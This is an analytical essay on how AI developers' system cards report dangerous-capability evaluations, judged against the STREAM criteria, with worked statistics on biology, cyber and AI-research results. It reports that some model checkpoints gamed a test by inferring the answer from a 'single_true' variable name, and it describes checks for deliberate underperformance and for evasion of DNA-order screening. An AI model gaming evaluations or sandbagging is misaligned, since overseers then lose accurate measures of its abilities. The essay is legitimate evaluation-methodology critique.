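| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, and any disagreement about it |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20, and a test with written answers graded by an AI model has to meet 23.

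The first elicitation criterion requires the developer to say whether the tested version was identical to the released one. If it wasn't, full credit requires an estimate of how much the two differ in ability. The second requires the developer to say which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get around them. For full credit, the developer must also give some measure of that effort, such as the hours spent, or a reason for not trying. The third requires the developer to list at least its prompting methods, sampling strategy, tools and scaffold, along with any fine-tuning. Full credit also requires the limits on time or tokens, how testers designed the prompts, and the data they used for fine-tuning.

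A developer earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for giving only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Because all the criteria count equally, a developer could say nothing about elicitation and still get 17 of 20 points (85%) for its reporting of a multiple-choice test. To guard against this, McCaslin and colleagues treat a card as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. Readers should therefore check which points a card lost before looking at the total.

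STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues intend this, since a clear description should let outsiders find the flaws. Such a description can reveal a biased set of questions or a tiny token budget, but only the transcripts would reveal a server that never started. In a sample answer, STREAM mentions checking transcripts for spurious failures, but it doesn't require this. A future version could add criteria for reporting how many transcripts the testers read, how they chose them, and what share of the failures they judged spurious.

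The sample answers also show that even a careful table can mislead. In one invented example, a model scores 52.6% with additional scaffolding and 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget. But the first score is the average of five runs and the second is the best of five, so the reader can't tell how much of the 11-point rise came from the budget and how much from picking the best run.

### What current cards state

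The three largest developers describe their tests differently. The table covers two cards from September 2026 and an older Google report on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Thresholds and conclusions | Information about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity, below High in AI self-improvement | Biology scores with and without a correction for refusals, some helpful-only scores, and summaries of outside tests |
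| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 | A helpful-only version took a test of running influence campaigns, and tests of coding and computer-use agents ran without the extra production safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm | A structured risk assessment covering weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment |

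A biology result for GPT-6 Astra shows how much the missing facts can matter. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a test by the research organisation FutureHouse, and made them open-ended. In each one, the model reads about an experiment that failed because of a serious error added to a published laboratory protocol, and must say how to fix it. Astra scored 41.36%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 54%. Of the four tests for the High level, this was the only one on which Astra fell short.

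Refusals were too few to explain the shortfall. When OpenAI counted them as correct, the score rose to 45.37%, a gain of about four questions of the roughly 14 Astra needed.

Chance could explain more of it. OpenAI gives confidence intervals for its jailbreak tests but not in its written account of this test. If the 108 questions are a random sample of similar problems, the 95% interval around the corrected score runs from about 36% to 55%, which just includes the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it is the 80th-percentile score of only 19 scientists, so it depends mainly on the scores of the one or two people near fourth place.

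The grading matters most, and OpenAI doesn't say who or what marked the written answers, or how often the marks agreed with an expert's. Astra got about 63 questions wrong on average. If an overly strict grader had wrongly rejected 14 of those answers, Astra would have reached the threshold with correct marking. STREAM calls for these grading details and the number of runs. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs either, although Astra's score of 41.36% would fit 134 correct answers over three runs of 108 questions.

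None of this changed OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway. But the same result would only weakly support a claim that a model lacks the skill.

Another of Astra's scores is harder to explain. On a test that OpenAI is retiring, the model is given five candidate proteins but isn't told that exactly one binds to the target. Both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. Astra may have named several candidates or none, which would make the 0% a poor measure of its biological knowledge, but OpenAI doesn't explain the score.

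OpenAI did disclose another problem with this test after analysing transcripts. Some earlier checkpoints had inferred that there was only one right answer from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI also retired a test of AI research skills, partly because some of the problems had been impossible to solve under the test conditions. It did not say how many, which would have been useful to readers because every attempt at an impossible problem is a spurious failure.

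Anthropic has been more specific about how it samples transcripts. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes its description of a check in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. If a grader that catches half of real cases flagged none of the 1,000, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%. But the sample mixed four versions of the model. If each supplied 250 transcripts, the limit for the final version alone would be about 2.4%. A check like this also doesn't look for broken tools or wrong answer keys.

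### Comparisons with the previous model

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic explains its CB-2 decision mainly by comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in that model. To check this reasoning, a reader needs to know what the weaknesses were and how Anthropic measured them. Under STREAM, that information counts only if it is in the same document.

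McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect. Each new model looks acceptable because it is only slightly better than the last, and nobody asks how capable it is in absolute terms. If five releases each improved on the previous one by 10%, the fifth would be 61% better than the starting point. Mowshowitz has the same worry about Anthropic's biology tests and doubts that the company's method would catch the model that finally makes a large difference.

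His example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic had teams of experts use the model for up to 16 hours on a scientific planning task. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

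The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion that the model hasn't reached CB-2. However, the teams also reported "significant operational issues". Anthropic attributed these to particular products and tool use, and said they weren't necessarily due to the model's ability, so they could be spurious failures. To judge how much they lowered the scores, a reader would need to know how many teams had problems and whether those teams' reports were less feasible than the others.

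The evidence that the model helped is also uncertain. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but this is their opinion. A comparison group working without the model would be better evidence. STREAM doesn't yet cover studies of this kind, although McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers explain how they chose the task and what its limitations were.

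To judge a percentage improvement, readers also need the starting figure. According to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on an internal test. If Opus 5.5 found about 50, the difference is only five vulnerabilities, which could easily be luck, but if it found 1,000, the difference is about 100 and probably real. Readers would also need to know whether both models had the same budget.

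Pairs of results are more useful when they separate ability from willingness. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reported that a helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own, and that the fully trained version refused. Readers could see that the safeguard worked and that the model would have done badly without it.

This kind of pair is especially important for Google's thresholds. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". A score lowered by refusals doesn't directly measure that.

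### What outside testers add

Outside testers can check whether a developer's conclusions hold under a different setup, and can run tests the developer hasn't built. The UK AI Security Institute ran one such test, The Last Ones, on two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. One checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one did so in 6 of 10. A high score on separate hacking puzzles wouldn't have shown that the model could link so many steps together.

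The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of attempts, a common formula for the 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives a range from 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and from 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so the two ranges overlap widely. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more successes would occur about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, the testers would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

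Three complete attacks, if genuine, show that the earlier checkpoint could finish the simulation, but they are too few to show whether it succeeds less than half the time. Any claim about progress between the checkpoints also requires that both had the same scaffold and token budget.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra show what better access can add. OpenAI gave SecureBio an ordinary pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards, and turned off its production classifiers for the capability tests. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the helpful-only version averaged 0.728, compared with 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol's helpful-only version. The average hid one Astra answer that was the first SecureBio had seen to get full marks for both the quality of the strategy and its success. SecureBio's experts doubted the strategy's efficiency and reliability,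 so it may not work in practice, and reporting that answer without the average would have exaggerated the improvement.

SecureBio and OpenAI also treat refusals differently. OpenAI counts them as correct in its adjusted scores, while SecureBio leaves them out. On SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI reported 55.78% before adjustment and 63.11% after. Leaving out the refused questions would give about 60%. SecureBio got 57.8% in its own test, close enough to 60% that chance could explain the difference. The gap between SecureBio's 57.8% and OpenAI's 63.11% comes mostly from the counting rule.

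Two tests of the same model can also reach different results because one gave it more help. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into an official release of a web browser and gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

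Differences in setup could account for the gap between the two results. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning effort and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. The browser attack took 29 hours on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours on the official one. The targets also differed, so the extra resources may explain only part of the gap. Readers can compare the two results only because OpenAI published these details.

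OpenAI says less about how many targets Astra failed to break. Those failures don't affect the claim that Astra can attack a hardened system at all. But one route to the Critical threshold requires working attacks on "many" such systems, and a reader can't judge whether Astra meets that requirement without knowing how many the experts tried.

Outside testers don't always get the released model. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, whereas early checkpoints are usually weaker. If the stronger version failed a test, the released model would probably fail it too, but it might also fail tests that the stronger version passed.

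METR also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore can't be confident that Mythos 5.2 stays below its threshold for automating AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had supported a similar conclusion by saying its measures showed no sustained twofold speed-up. METR's range includes a factor of two, which weakens Anthropic's case. But the estimate was for a newer internal model, and Mowshowitz says only that the two are reasonably close in ability.

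Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. To judge their results, a reader also needs to know how long they had, which versions they tested and whether they could see the model's reasoning. A team with three days may spend all of them getting its scaffold to work. METR would have underrated o1 if it had run out of time before adapting its scaffold.

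STREAM calls for system cards to state how long the developer's own safety staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that this has sometimes been only hours or days. System cards should also state how long outside testers had, because a late start can weaken their tests as well as rush their interpretation of the results.

### What developers withhold and why

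Critics have complained about missing reports as well as missing details. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. A report published after release can still inform later decisions, but by then people are already using the model.

Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that outsiders should be able to follow each step from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers get a summary of the developer's judgement that they can only partly trace back to the evidence. A report's length, such as the 217 pages of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, doesn't guarantee that it includes every step.

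Checklists have a similar weakness if they record only that a detail exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers disclose. One entry describes a hacking benchmark with eight challenges covering four skills, and notes that the developer described the test environment and elicitation, including the model's ability to run Bash and Python code. Knowing which tools the model had is useful, but each challenge is worth 12.5 percentage points, so the number of attempts and the cause of each failure could decide the result.

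Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into, their exact configurations and how the attacks worked, because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. It did the same for Sandbox Bench, an internal test in which Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of those flaws were previously unknown. Readers therefore can't judge how difficult the targets were. This reason no longer applies once the makers fix the flaws, so a developer could commit to publishing the details then.

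Test contamination is a longer-lasting reason to keep questions private. If a developer publishes them, later models may learn the answers in training, as may have happened with ExploitBench. OpenAI has kept its 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge private since it created them, and it based its newest biology tests on unpublished experimental data. But outsiders can't check private questions for ambiguity or wrong answer keys. As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer publish one sample question with the dangerous parts removed and say whether it is typical.

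Neither reason applies to most of the facts in the list above. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model had five attempts, that 12% of its answers were refusals or that an AI model did the grading, and these facts don't reveal any test questions. McCaslin and colleagues expect that developers could meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, so the work involved is a weak reason to omit them.

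Elicitation methods are harder to disclose, because a prompt that brings out more of a model's knowledge of pathogens would also help someone misuse the model, and a scaffold may be a trade secret. STREAM allows a developer to leave out such details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms in the card that the elicitation was rigorous.

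This protects the details, but readers then have to trust the independent party instead of the developer. An afternoon spent reading a summary would make its confirmation weak evidence, much weaker than if it had read the transcripts and rerun some of the tests. It may also be reluctant to criticise a developer that controls its access to the next model. The statement should therefore cover what the party examined, how long it had, and whether the developer could change the wording before publication.
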